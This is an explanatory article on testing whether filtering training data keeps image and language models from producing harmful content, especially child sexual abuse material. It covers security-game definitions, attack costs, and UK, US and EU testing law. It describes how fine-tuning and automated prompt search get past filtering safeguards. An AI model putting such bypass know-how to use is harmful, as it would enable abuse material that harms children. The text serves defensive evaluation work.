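# How to test whether filtering training data stops a model from producing harmful content

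## What a claim about data filtering says

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. Developers filter the data by removing some of those examples before training, hoping that the model will then lack an unwanted ability. Developers and researchers have filtered sexual images from the training data of image models, text on dangerous biology from that of language models, and certain viral sequences from that of biological models. Child-safety organisations recommend filtering as a measure against AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). But people who say a filter "works" can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

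### What filtering changes, and what other safeguards change

A text-to-image model turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description, called the prompt. To train one, a developer collects millions or billions of captioned images, adds noise to them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at recovering each picture with the caption as a guide. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Both kinds of model learn what a dog is from examples, and would have little to learn from if the data contained no dogs and nothing much like a dog.

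Concept filtering relies on that dependence. The developer runs a detector over the data and removes every detected example of a chosen concept, which need not be the content the developer is worried about. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing images of children as a defence against CSAM. CSAM was the unwanted concept, which the model should be unable to produce, and "child", meaning any depiction of a person under 18, was the filtered concept, which the researchers removed from the data.

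Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests without changing the data it learned from. Output filters change neither the data nor the model, but use a separate program to check the model's output and block it if necessary. Unlearning is closer to filtering in its aim, since it tries to remove an ability, but it does so by further training a model that already has it. Companies combine these measures. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing abuse material from training data, training models not to generate harmful outputs, and monitoring what users upload and request. The company presents data removal as the step that keeps the ability from forming "in the first instance".

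That difference matters most once the weights are public. The developer of a closed-weight model, which users reach only through a service, can filter everything that goes in and out, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it however they like. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that people have consistently undone earlier safeguards for open models within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and sometimes fewer. They hypothesize that a model that never learned the harmful material will be much harder to fine-tune into producing harmful content.

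In their own experiments, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights, but the filtered models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. So even if a model hasn't learned this information in training, a person may still be able to use the model to work with it.

### Removal, difficulty and impossibility

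A developer who says that a filter works may be making one of three claims. The removal claim is that the filter removed most of the targeted material from the training data. The difficulty claim is that people now find the content harder to obtain from the model. The impossibility claim is that the model cannot produce the content at all. Developers can easily shift from one claim to another in public statements.

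The removal claim is about a dataset, so testers can check it without training a model. They need a random sample of the training data, labelled by hand, to measure the detector's recall, which is the share of unwanted examples it finds. They also need the number of unwanted examples that remain in the full dataset after filtering. The best detector that Creţu and colleagues tried found about 94% of the images of children, but it would still miss millions in a dataset of billions.

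A difficulty claim compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A filtered model may rarely produce the target image because of the filter, or because the model is small and draws everything badly. To find out which, testers train matched models, identical except that one had its data filtered, then attack both in the same way and compare the effort required. The result applies only to the kind of attack they used. Direct misuse uses only the released model's inputs, while model adaptation first changes its weights, for instance by fine-tuning. A filter that slows one kind of attack may do nothing against the other.

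No experiment can establish the impossibility claim. Creţu and colleagues explain that the theory of text-to-image models is too immature for a proof, and that a complete test would mean trying every possible prompt with every possible noise input. Failed attacks therefore can't prove the claim, however many there are, though a single successful one would refute it. A developer can defend the narrower claim that specified attackers would need more time or more attempts than they are likely to spend.

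Removing 94% of the examples of unwanted content does not necessarily make that content much harder for a model to produce. The effect depends on how many examples the model needs, and on whether it needs examples of that content at all.

### Why removing the harmful examples may not be enough

Image models can combine concepts that never appeared together in their training data, which researchers call compositional generalisation. For example, a model that has learned what avocados and chairs look like may draw an avocado-shaped chair. This makes it hard to choose which concept to filter. If a developer deleted every CSAM image from a dataset, the model could still learn about children from family photographs and about sexual acts from adult pornography.

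The cleanest demonstration comes from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), in which Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small diffusion models (image models that work by removing noise) on pictures of shapes that varied in three ways: circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the training data included only a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in exactly one property, so it contained no small blue triangles. The models could not draw a small blue triangle early in training, but quite suddenly became able to around the 40th pass through the data.

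Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple calculation. To draw a small blue triangle, a model needs control of shape, colour and size all at once. Suppose it acquires each ability with probability $p$ at every training step, independently of the others, and never loses it. After $t$ steps it has any one ability with probability $1-(1-p)^t$, and it has all $n$ of them with probability

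$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

If $p = 0.05$, then after 20 steps the model has each ability with probability 0.64, but has all three with probability only 0.26. After 40 steps, these probabilities are 0.87 and 0.66, so the probability of having all three lags at first but then catches up quickly.

If filtering keeps the model from ever learning one of the components, that factor stays at zero and so does the product, which is the reason to remove a component. If filtering only makes the component rarer, the model learns it more slowly, and the product should rise later instead of staying at zero. Creţu and colleagues conclude that to prevent CSAM, a developer has to remove either images of children or images of sexually explicit conduct, and that removing either also removes the abuse images themselves. They chose to remove children because that category is narrower and its definition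 is easier to agree on.

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures of one combination between 0 and 300. Their models learned to change colour after about ten examples, but learned to change shape only above a higher threshold. Okawa and colleagues suggest that an imperfect filter might therefore be enough if it keeps the number of examples of a concept below its threshold. This may be right for some concepts, but the thresholds differed even between two properties of a toy triangle, and nobody can infer from them how many photographs a large model needs to learn what a child looks like.

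Composition also fails, sometimes for no obvious reason. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open-weight model, readily draws lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggles to recolour a panda, changing the background or the lighting instead. In one of their toy datasets, where the training combinations were further apart, a model drew triangles when asked for circles, and fine-tuning did not fix the error. They found part of the same pattern in photographs of faces, and they warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models. Composition is therefore a reason to distrust a filter that removes only the harmful examples, but evaluators still have to measure whether a particular model will combine a particular pair of concepts.

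### Who has used filtering, and who has promised to

In an early attempt in 2021, Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from the training data of GLIDE, an OpenAI text-to-image model, to stop it from producing problematic images of people. Creţu and colleagues report that the GLIDE team could not afterwards get the model to draw a person. This is decent evidence that getting such images from the model is difficult with the prompts the team tried. But hardly any commercial developer would accept a model that can't draw people.

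Stable Diffusion 2.x used a milder filter. Its developers scored the images in their dataset for sexual and other unsafe content and trained without the high-scoring ones. Creţu and colleagues also recount later work that found the models could still produce sexually explicit pictures. The developers had never specified exactly which concept they were removing, so outsiders could not easily tell why the filter failed.

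The current recommendations date from 2024 and come from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with responsible technology. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) advises developers to remove abuse material from training data. Citing experiments by Okawa and colleagues, it also advises them to keep depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. People who repeat this advice often omit two details. Thorn addresses the advice about separating children from adult content to developers of open-source models, and asks for "best efforts". It also makes difficulty claims about the benefit, expecting misuse to become "more difficult", with or without fine-tuning, and innocent prompts to lead to fewer accidental outputs.

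Thorn (2024) announced in April of that year that nine companies had committed to the underlying principles: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. OpenAI's own announcement adds Amazon. The principles are looser than the detailed advice, and the companies did not all repeat them in the same words:

- Meta (2024) committed to "addressing" the risk that arises when depictions of children sit alongside adult sexual content in training data, and said that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".
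- OpenAI (2024) listed the detection and removal of abuse material, and did not list the separation of children from adult content.
- Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* names that separation as a commitment of its own.

A pledge to follow the principles is therefore weak evidence that a company filters children out of any training data. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies had filtered training datasets for abuse material, based on figures that the companies supplied and Thorn did not verify. It warned that removing such material "isn't enough" because of composition, and that more companies needed measures against that risk.

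Statements from 2026 do little to fill the gap. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends five safeguards for AI systems: detecting attempts at misuse, refusing requests, human oversight, labelling synthetic content and continuous monitoring. Filtering training data is not among them. OpenAI still filters its data, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which mentions "rigorous filtering" in the data pipeline. But that phrase supports at most a removal claim, and only weakly without a recall figure. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that Creţu makes the same complaint about the industry at large, saying that many companies publicly endorse the recommendations without disclosing which measures they have deployed or how well these work.

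### The child-filtering study and the order of an evaluation

Creţu and colleagues tried to supply the missing evidence in a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images, then trained image models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without the images their chosen detector had flagged. Because testing for CSAM itself is illegal, they tested how hard it was to generate a picture of a child wearing glasses. They attacked the models with prompts alone and also after further training, and human raters judged the pictures. They concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also affected harmless requests. Prompts for playgrounds worked less well, and the women generated for "mother" looked older.

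An evaluation of this kind proceeds in the following order, and a weakness in an early step carries through to all the later ones.

1. Define the unwanted concept, the filtered concept and the attacker, and set them down as a security game, a random experiment that the attacker wins if the model yields the target output.
2. Establish what the law and research ethics allow testers to produce, possess and look at.
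3. Choose a proxy concept, which is harmless content to test in place of content that is illegal or dangerous to produce.
4. Measure the detector's recall on hand-labelled training data and estimate how many examples the filter leaves behind.
5. Train matched models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.
6. Fix the labelling function, the rule, person or program that decides whether an output counts as a win.
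7. Attack both models by direct misuse and work out the query cost Q_α, the smallest number of queries that gives the attacker at least probability α of one success.
8. Repeat the attack after model adaptation if attackers could obtain the weights, or if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.
9. Word the final claim so that it covers the models, attackers and budgets in the test, and no others.

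## Stating the claim as a security game

Before testing whether a filter makes content hard to obtain, testers have to agree on what an attacker may do and what counts as success. Cryptographers do this by describing security as a game. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) sets out the usual form. An attacker plays against a challenger, which stands in for the system and its honest users, and wins if a specified event happens. Both may make random choices, and the rules govern all of these choices, so each attacker has a definite probability of winning. A system is secure if every efficient attacker's probability of winning is very close to a target, usually 0 or 1/2.

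### A simple game from cryptography

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The standard game has four steps.

1. The challenger generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get $b$, which is 0 or 1, encrypts $m_b$, and gives the attacker the result.
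4. The attacker guesses $b$ and wins if the guess is right.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, which is the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2.

If a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key, see which result matches the challenger's, and win every time without decrypting anything. An eavesdropper could use the same trick to tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no". A developer who had promised only that nobody could recover the secret key would have kept that promise, even though the product revealed information about the messages.

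### Games about training data

Researchers brought such games into machine learning to study privacy. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a certain infection, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they had it. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe the basic game. The challenger draws a training set from a population of records and flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on tails, draws a new one from the population. The challenger then trains the model and gives it to the attacker along with the chosen record, and the attacker guesses how the coin landed.

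Small differences in the rules can change the result. In one variant, the challenger makes sure that a record drawn from the population is not also in the training set. Suppose a single record makes up half of the population. It is almost certainly in the training set, so the challenger can hardly ever present it as an outsider. An attacker who answers "member" for that record and "outsider" for every other wins about three-quarters of the time without looking at the model. A tester who saw only the success rate would conclude that the model leaks.

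Salem and colleagues therefore measure success against a baseline, the attacker's success rate without access to the model. They also separate black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box attackers, who have the weights. They don't think any one game suits every purpose, and advise designers to build the game around the threat they have in mind.

### The game for a filtered image model

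In Creţu and colleagues' game, the adversary tries to obtain an image rather than guess a coin flip, so the target probability of success is 0 instead of 1/2.

Write $M$ for the text-to-image model, $p$ for a prompt and $z$ for the random noise that the model turns into a picture. The output is an image $x = M(p, z)$. An attacker $\mathcal{A}(T, P, Z)$ is a combination of choices:

- $T$ is the adaptation algorithm, which turns $M$ into another model $M'$. It consists of a technique such as fine-tuning, a dataset to use with it, and a seed for its random choices.
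- $P$ and $Z$ form the prompting strategy, a probability distribution from which the attacker draws prompts and noise.

The game also needs a labelling function $L$, which assigns an image one or more labels, and a list $\bar{l}$ of the labels the attacker wants. The game then runs as follows.

1. The attacker adapts the model, giving $M' = T(M)$.
2. The attacker draws a prompt and noise, $(p, z) \sim (P, Z)$.
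3. The adapted model generates an image, $x = M'(p, z)$.
4. The attacker wins if $L(x) = \bar{l}$.

For the study's stand-in target, a child wearing glasses, $L$ could return two labels, one for whether the image shows a child and one for whether that child wears glasses. Then $\bar{l}$ would be (yes, yes).

The same game covers direct misuse if $T$ is the identity function, $T_{\mathrm{id}}(M) = M$, so that step 1 changes nothing. Users of a closed-weight model are normally limited to this case, with noise that the service draws from its default distribution. If the provider sells fine-tuning, they can also choose among the adaptation algorithms on offer and supply their own data. People who download an open-weight model can choose $T$, $P$ and $Z$ freely.

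An attacker may want more than the bare content, such as a photorealistic picture or the likeness of a particular person. Testers can cover this by adding labels to $L$ and $\bar{l}$. Each added requirement lowers the probability of winning or leaves it unchanged, so the choice of labels affects how strong a filter looks. Raters in the study judged the children in images from filtered models to be roughly seven years older than those from unfiltered models given the same kind of prompt. A game that also required the child to look young would have made the filter look better. Whether testers should add that requirement depends on what real attackers want.

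### Concepts and filters

To specify the filter, Creţu and colleagues define a concept $c$ by a property $P_c$ (unrelated to the prompt distribution $P$), which an object either has or lacks, and a rule $L_c$. The rule returns True if an image depicts an object with the property and False otherwise. For the concept "child", the property is being a person under 18.

Let $D$ be the training data, a collection of pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its caption, and let $C$ be the set of all concepts that the images depict. The developer chooses a subset $C'$ of these concepts to filter. The examples to remove are

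$$D_{C'} = \{(x, y) \in D : L_c(x) = \text{True for at least one } c \in C'\},$$

and the developer trains the model on the remainder, $D \setminus D_{C'}$.

This describes a perfect filter, since $L_c$ is right about every image by definition. A real detector only approximates $L_c$, so its filtered dataset still contains part of $D_{C'}$ and has lost some images outside $D_{C'}$. Whether an image belongs to $D_{C'}$ depends only on the image, so an image of an empty classroom stays in the data even if its caption mentions pupils.

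The definition leaves the developer with four design choices, and an evaluator needs to know all of them.

1. Which concepts to filter. The set $C'$ may contain the unwanted concept, one of its components, or something much broader, like the pictures of people that the GLIDE team removed.
2. How to define each one. The study counted paintings, sculptures and partial views of a body as depictions of a child. Otherwise a model might learn a child's shape from artworks and combine it with the look of real skin.
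3. How to detect each one. People can label images by hand, but at billions of images most developers will turn to automated detectors.
4. Which parts of the model to train from scratch on the filtered data.

The last choice is easy to overlook. A model of the Stable Diffusion type has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder that converts images to and from a compressed form, and a denoising network that generates the image. Training all three is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoising network and use ready-made versions of the other two, as Creţu and colleagues did in their main experiments. But the ready-made text encoder may have been trained on plenty of text and pictures about children. In that case, "we filtered the training data" is true only of the data used to train the denoising network, and a careful claim would specify that.

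### How long an attack has to take

Cryptographers accept an attacker's probability of winning only if it is negligible, which means it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as a security parameter grows. The security parameter is a number, such as the key length, that designers can increase. Image models have no equivalent number that a developer can increase to make the attacker's chances shrink this way.

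Creţu and colleagues use time instead. They call a model secure against a given attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \geq t_{\max}.$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, which is zero for direct misuse, and $t_2$ is the time needed to generate and check one image. The query cost $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts, which testers can calculate from the success rate of a single attempt. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, the time an attack should take. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example.

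For a closed-weight model without a fine-tuning service, $t_1$ is zero, so all the protection has to come from $Q_\alpha$. Suppose that generating and checking an image takes ten seconds. To last twenty years, or about 630 million seconds, an attack would have to require about 63 million queries. The filtered models in the study produced a picture of a child wearing glasses within 12 queries with 95% probability, which would take at most two minutes.

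An open-weight model needs a large $t_1$, because an attacker who adapts it can then get the content in a few queries. Creţu and colleagues say that defences should aim to make adaptation about as much work as training a model from scratch. No filter could do better, since the game lets an attacker choose a $T$ that discards the weights of $M$ and trains a new model on unfiltered data. The original Stable Diffusion 1.x models took tens of thousands of hours of GPU time to train (GPUs are the processors used for training). Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their own, smaller-scale filtered models in 16 minutes on a single GPU. Personalisation, which teaches a model to reproduce one particular person, took 36 minutes.

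The condition has some weaknesses as a standard. It leaves out hardware. A training run of 50,000 GPU-hours would take almost six years on one GPU but about ten days on 200, so even the strongest filter an open-weight model allows would fall well short of a 20-year $t_{\max}$. The condition also assumes that each attacker works alone. Creţu and colleagues expect perpetrators to collude and share costs, and once one of them adapts an open-weight model and shares it, $t_1$ for everyone else is the time it takes to download a file. Some may also tolerate days of computing because they consider it less risky than obtaining abuse images of real children. A developer who uses the condition should therefore state the hardware along with $t_{\max}$, and count $t_1$ once per group of attackers.

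### Where the analogy with cryptography fails

Cryptographers can often make claims about every efficient attacker, including those whose methods nobody has thought of. They do this by reduction, showing that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard.

Shoup gives such a proof for ElGamal, a public-key scheme that hides a message by multiplying it by a secret number that should look random to an outsider. The proof relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell a genuine number of this kind from a random one. Suppose an attacker, by whatever method, wins the two-message game noticeably more than half the time. Someone who wants to know whether a number is genuine can then play the challenger, use the number to encrypt one of the attacker's two messages, and see whether the attacker guesses correctly.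 The attacker wins at the usual higher rate if the number is genuine, but exactly half the time if it is random, because the encrypted message then contains no information about $b$. The difference between the two rates distinguishes genuine numbers from random ones, which contradicts the assumption.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) applies the same method to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof shows that the full system is at least as hard to attack as a simpler, randomised classifier that the attacker cannot query. Nobody has proved that the simpler classifier is hard to attack, but that assumption is easier to test. Creţu and colleagues have no comparable assumption for filtered image models, because they know of no hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to make such a model draw a child.

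This changes what a number of queries means. Bellare and Rogaway's *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption* (2004) analyses a scheme that applies the old DES cipher three times with separate keys. Treating the cipher as ideal, it proves that any attacker's advantage stays small until the attacker has made about $2^{78}$ queries, or 300 billion trillion. Under that assumption, the figure is a minimum for every attacker. The 12 queries in the child-filtering study are closer to a maximum, because they were the number needed with one way of writing prompts, and a better way would need fewer. When Creţu and colleagues used a program to search for good prompts, the figure dropped from 12 to 9 on one dataset and from 9 to 7 on the other. A large measured $Q_\alpha$ may therefore reflect either a strong filter or a tester who missed better prompts.

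Guarantees against all attackers do exist in machine learning, though Salem and colleagues call such proofs rare. Their main example is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, set the limit. An attacker who tries to tell which of two datasets, differing in one record, produced the model has an advantage of at most

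$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, that is about 0.05, however clever the attacker. But the guarantee concerns one record at a time, and a model can learn what a child looks like from any of thousands of photographs.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see this as a general problem with generative models. They argue that removing a concept is not a well-defined task, unlike removing the influence of one data point. Earlier work on fooling image classifiers limited attackers to tiny pixel changes, which allowed researchers to certify some defences mathematically. Attackers on a generative model can write any prompt and may be able to change the weights too. The paper also points out that some wins are worthless, as when an attacker asks a language model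 to repeat harmful text from the prompt. It recommends studying small, formally defined problems for scientific purposes, while accepting that demonstrations on less well-defined ones can still expose real dangers.

Creţu and colleagues' game is a step in that direction. It fixes the attacker, the model and the winning condition, so another team can repeat the test. It can't guarantee anything about attackers outside the test, so testers who report a favourable result also have to list the combinations of $T$, $P$ and $Z$ they tried.

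### Whether to aim for absolute prevention

Creţu and colleagues also doubt that filtering should aim to prevent CSAM in absolute terms, and write that this goal "might not even be decidable". Their worry is about the labelling function. Their raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and they expect more disagreement about what counts as sexual conduct. If people can't agree on which images count as CSAM, the claim that a model never produces it has no settled meaning.

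In computer science, "undecidable" also has a stricter sense, which is that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) use it in that sense in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, a program that checks its output can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some rules, such as a rule against programs that would do a certain thing when run. *LLM Censorship* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from an older theorem about programs, with the caveat that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers.

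That obstacle doesn't apply to a filtered image model. There are finitely many pictures of a fixed size, so in principle somebody could label each one correctly, but people would disagree about the labels. Better definitions and more careful raters can reduce that disagreement, though they couldn't remove a mathematical impossibility. Amer and colleagues' advice to replace "never" with a tolerated error rate under a stated use and a stated adversary still applies in both cases.

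Creţu and colleagues propose that a defence should stop the model from producing images that perpetrators would find useful, so that it is no longer an attractive tool for them. This goal is helpful because it focuses on what attackers do with a model. A filter would partly succeed under this goal if it left the model able to produce only blurred, unrecognisable pictures, even if a strict rater could still find a child in one of them.

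Adopting the goal would be wasted effort, though, without knowing what perpetrators find useful, and researchers know little about that. Creţu and colleagues call for studies of the generated material in today's collections, and say that without such knowledge nobody can be certain that a defence is a real barrier. The goal also leaves out some harms. A picture that its maker considers a failure can still humiliate the child it resembles, and an ordinary user can get an abusive image without seeking one. Developers should probably treat usefulness to perpetrators as one winning condition among several, and report the stricter condition next to it.

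### The same game for a language model

The game also applies to text, with few changes. Suppose a developer removes everything about cricket from a language model's training data, and testers want to know whether the model can still explain the sport's rules. Because the subject is harmless, the testers can publish every detail of the test.

| Part of the game | Image model filtered of children | Language model filtered of cricket |
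|---|---|---|
| $D_{C'}$, the data to remove | Captioned images that show a child | Documents that describe or report on cricket |
| $T$, the adaptation | None, fine-tuning or personalisation | None, or fine-tuning on a stated number of cricket documents |
| $P$, the prompts | Requests for a child wearing glasses | Questions about the rules, none containing the answer |
| $Z$, the randomness | The noise that becomes the picture | The random numbers that settle each next word |
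| $L$, the labelling function | Human raters | An examiner with an answer key |
| $\bar{l}$, the labels that win | Child, wearing glasses | Answers the question, correct |

The attacker wins if the examiner marks the answer as both relevant and correct. The four design choices still apply, but in different forms. Articles about the insect should stay in the data, and the developer has to decide whether to remove a long novel that contains one village match. A detector that searches for the word "cricket" would get both wrong, either by removing text that should stay or by keeping text that should go. Language models have no separate drawing network, so the question about trained parts becomes whether the developer started from scratch or from an existing model, and whether anybody filtered the data for later training stages, such as the example conversations that teach a model to answer questions.

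Banning prompts that contain the answer rules out the worthless wins that Rando and colleagues describe. It also narrows the claim, because the cricket test would measure what the model knows rather than what it can do when the prompt includes a rulebook.

Tests on text also need a baseline for guessing, as membership inference does. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing about cricket wins a quarter of the time and has a 95% chance of at least one correct answer in 11 queries. That is close to the 12 queries in the image study, even though the filter in this example would have worked perfectly. To correct for guessing, Salem and colleagues' measure of advantage subtracts the guessing rate and divides by one minus that rate, so a model with 40% correct answers scores $(0.40 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.2$.

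Even with open questions, a text attacker has more trouble telling whether an attempt succeeded than an image attacker, who can see the result at a glance. Someone who asks how a batter can be out doesn't know the answer, and may be unable to pick the one correct reply out of a dozen confidently worded ones. The time condition includes this checking in $t_2$, and for text it may be the slowest part of the attack.

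## What law and research ethics allow testers to do

The most direct test of a filter against CSAM would be to ask the model for CSAM and count how often it produces it. For most testers that would be a crime. Each success would leave an illegal image on the tester's computer, and nobody can know beforehand how many there will be. Even a test in which the model produced nothing illegal could expose the tester to prosecution, because many legal systems also punish attempts. Later steps would add further offences. Sending the images to raters is distribution, and reproducing an attack that fine-tunes the model on abuse images requires possessing them. Creţu and colleagues give both legal and ethical reasons for using pictures of children wearing glasses instead.

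### The law in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American prosecutors can use two sets of federal provisions against AI-generated sexual images of children. The child pornography statutes (sections 2252A and 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code) cover computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Section 1466A covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Prosecutors need section 1466A because the Supreme Court, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), struck down a broader ban on virtual images that are neither obscene nor made with real children. Defendants charged under the child pornography statutes can still argue that no actual minor was used to produce the image, unless it shows an identifiable one. It is unclear how much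 that argument would help a defendant whose model was trained on photographs of real children.

Neither set of provisions exempts research or safety testing. The closest exception is a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That may protect somebody who comes across illegal material by accident, but a tester couldn't rely on it for a planned experiment.

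According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, British law has covered realistic synthetic images since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs". It is an offence to make, distribute or possess them. A 2009 Act covers cartoon-like images. A criminal lawyer quoted by Mondaq says it is somewhat uncertain which offence applies to a picture that looks realistic but is still recognisably synthetic. A tester who had such a picture would still face a possession charge under one Act or the other.

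In England and Wales, people charged with possessing or showing indecent images of children can defend themselves by proving they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason. But it expected courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to having the material. A tester who could have used a harmless proxy concept would find it hard to show they had no alternative.

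The legitimate-reason defence doesn't cover making an image, which is what a test does. The exceptions for making images cover the security services and people who need to make them to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) added Ofcom, the communications regulator, and people assisting it. An AI developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but would have to do so as a defendant in a criminal trial. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as either blocked by law from testing or exposed to significant legal risk.

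Directive 2011/93/EU sets a minimum standard that European Union member states write into their own criminal law. They must punish people who intentionally and "without right" produce, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including realistic images. According to an explanatory passage in the directive, the phrase "without right" allows member states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. Member states may also choose not to punish someone who makes realistic images solely for private use, on conditions that include using no real abuse material and creating no risk of spreading the result. The directive therefore gives testers no EU-wide permission, and a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

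International teams have to satisfy several legal systems. Creţu and her co-authors worked at institutions in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They note that laws around the world criminalise photographic AI-generated material in the likeness of real children, while the legal status of fictional depictions varies and remains disputed for some AI-generated images. A team that wanted to use the real content would have to follow the strictest law that applied to any of its members, or keep the members it covers away from the images.

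Testers can't always avoid these laws by using sexual images of adults who look young. *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), an article by the London law firm PCB Byrne, describes new British offences that take effect on 6 November 2026. They include possessing pornographic images of a person who is under 16 or pretends to be. AI-generated images count if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. Having a legitimate reason is a defence, as it is for possessing other illegal images, but a tester would still need a court to accept it.

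### The British power to authorise testing

In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers do work that would otherwise be illegal. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to allow this, but only for testing technology for CSAM. Lord Hanson, the responsible Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

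Parliament passed the proposal as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). They allow the Secretary of State to create, by regulations, a defence for authorised people who test technology for one of two purposes:

- to investigate whether somebody made or adapted it to create prohibited material
- to find out whether people could use it to create such material.

Evaluating a filter fits the second purpose. The defence could cover many offences, including making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children. But the list of covered offences does not include the new offence about people who pretend to be under 16. An authorised tester might therefore be protected when producing indecent images of children, but not when using content covered by the new offence as a stand-in. Ministers can amend the list.

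The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once ministers have drafted regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until they do, a British developer who asks a model for CSAM faces the same legal risk as before.

The Act also does not settle who will qualify as a tester. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, expects to be one. IWF (2025) lists AI developers and other child-protection organisations as other possible testers, and the UK government memorandum adds civil servants. University researchers could presumably apply, but neither document mentions them. Their omission matters because the most detailed public evidence about child filtering comes from academics with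 no commercial stake in the results.

The Act allows ministers to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They can also make breaches a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The government asked for this power in case an authorised tester seriously breached the safety conditions. Parliament will vote on the regulations, but not on individual authorisations or on conditions that the Secretary of State sets administratively. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), a group will work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers who may find the work distressing.

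The same Act also poses a problem for tests that adapt a model. It creates an offence of making or adapting a "thing", including a program, for use in creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also bans possessing or supplying one. In late August 2026 the official online copy of the Act still showed the offence as not in force, though Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that adapting a model for this purpose was already illegal. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to create abuse material. But a tester who fine-tuned a filtered model to see whether it would produce CSAM would be doing much the same thing for a different reason. Once the offence is in force, they would need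 either an authorisation or the Act's separate defence for preventing crime.

Authorisation is also voluntary. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. When asked in Parliament about a legal requirement to test, Narayan said for the government that no option was "off the table", but did not commit to a requirement (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers who do not want to know what their models can do may therefore leave them untested.

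### How the child-filtering study limited its own risks

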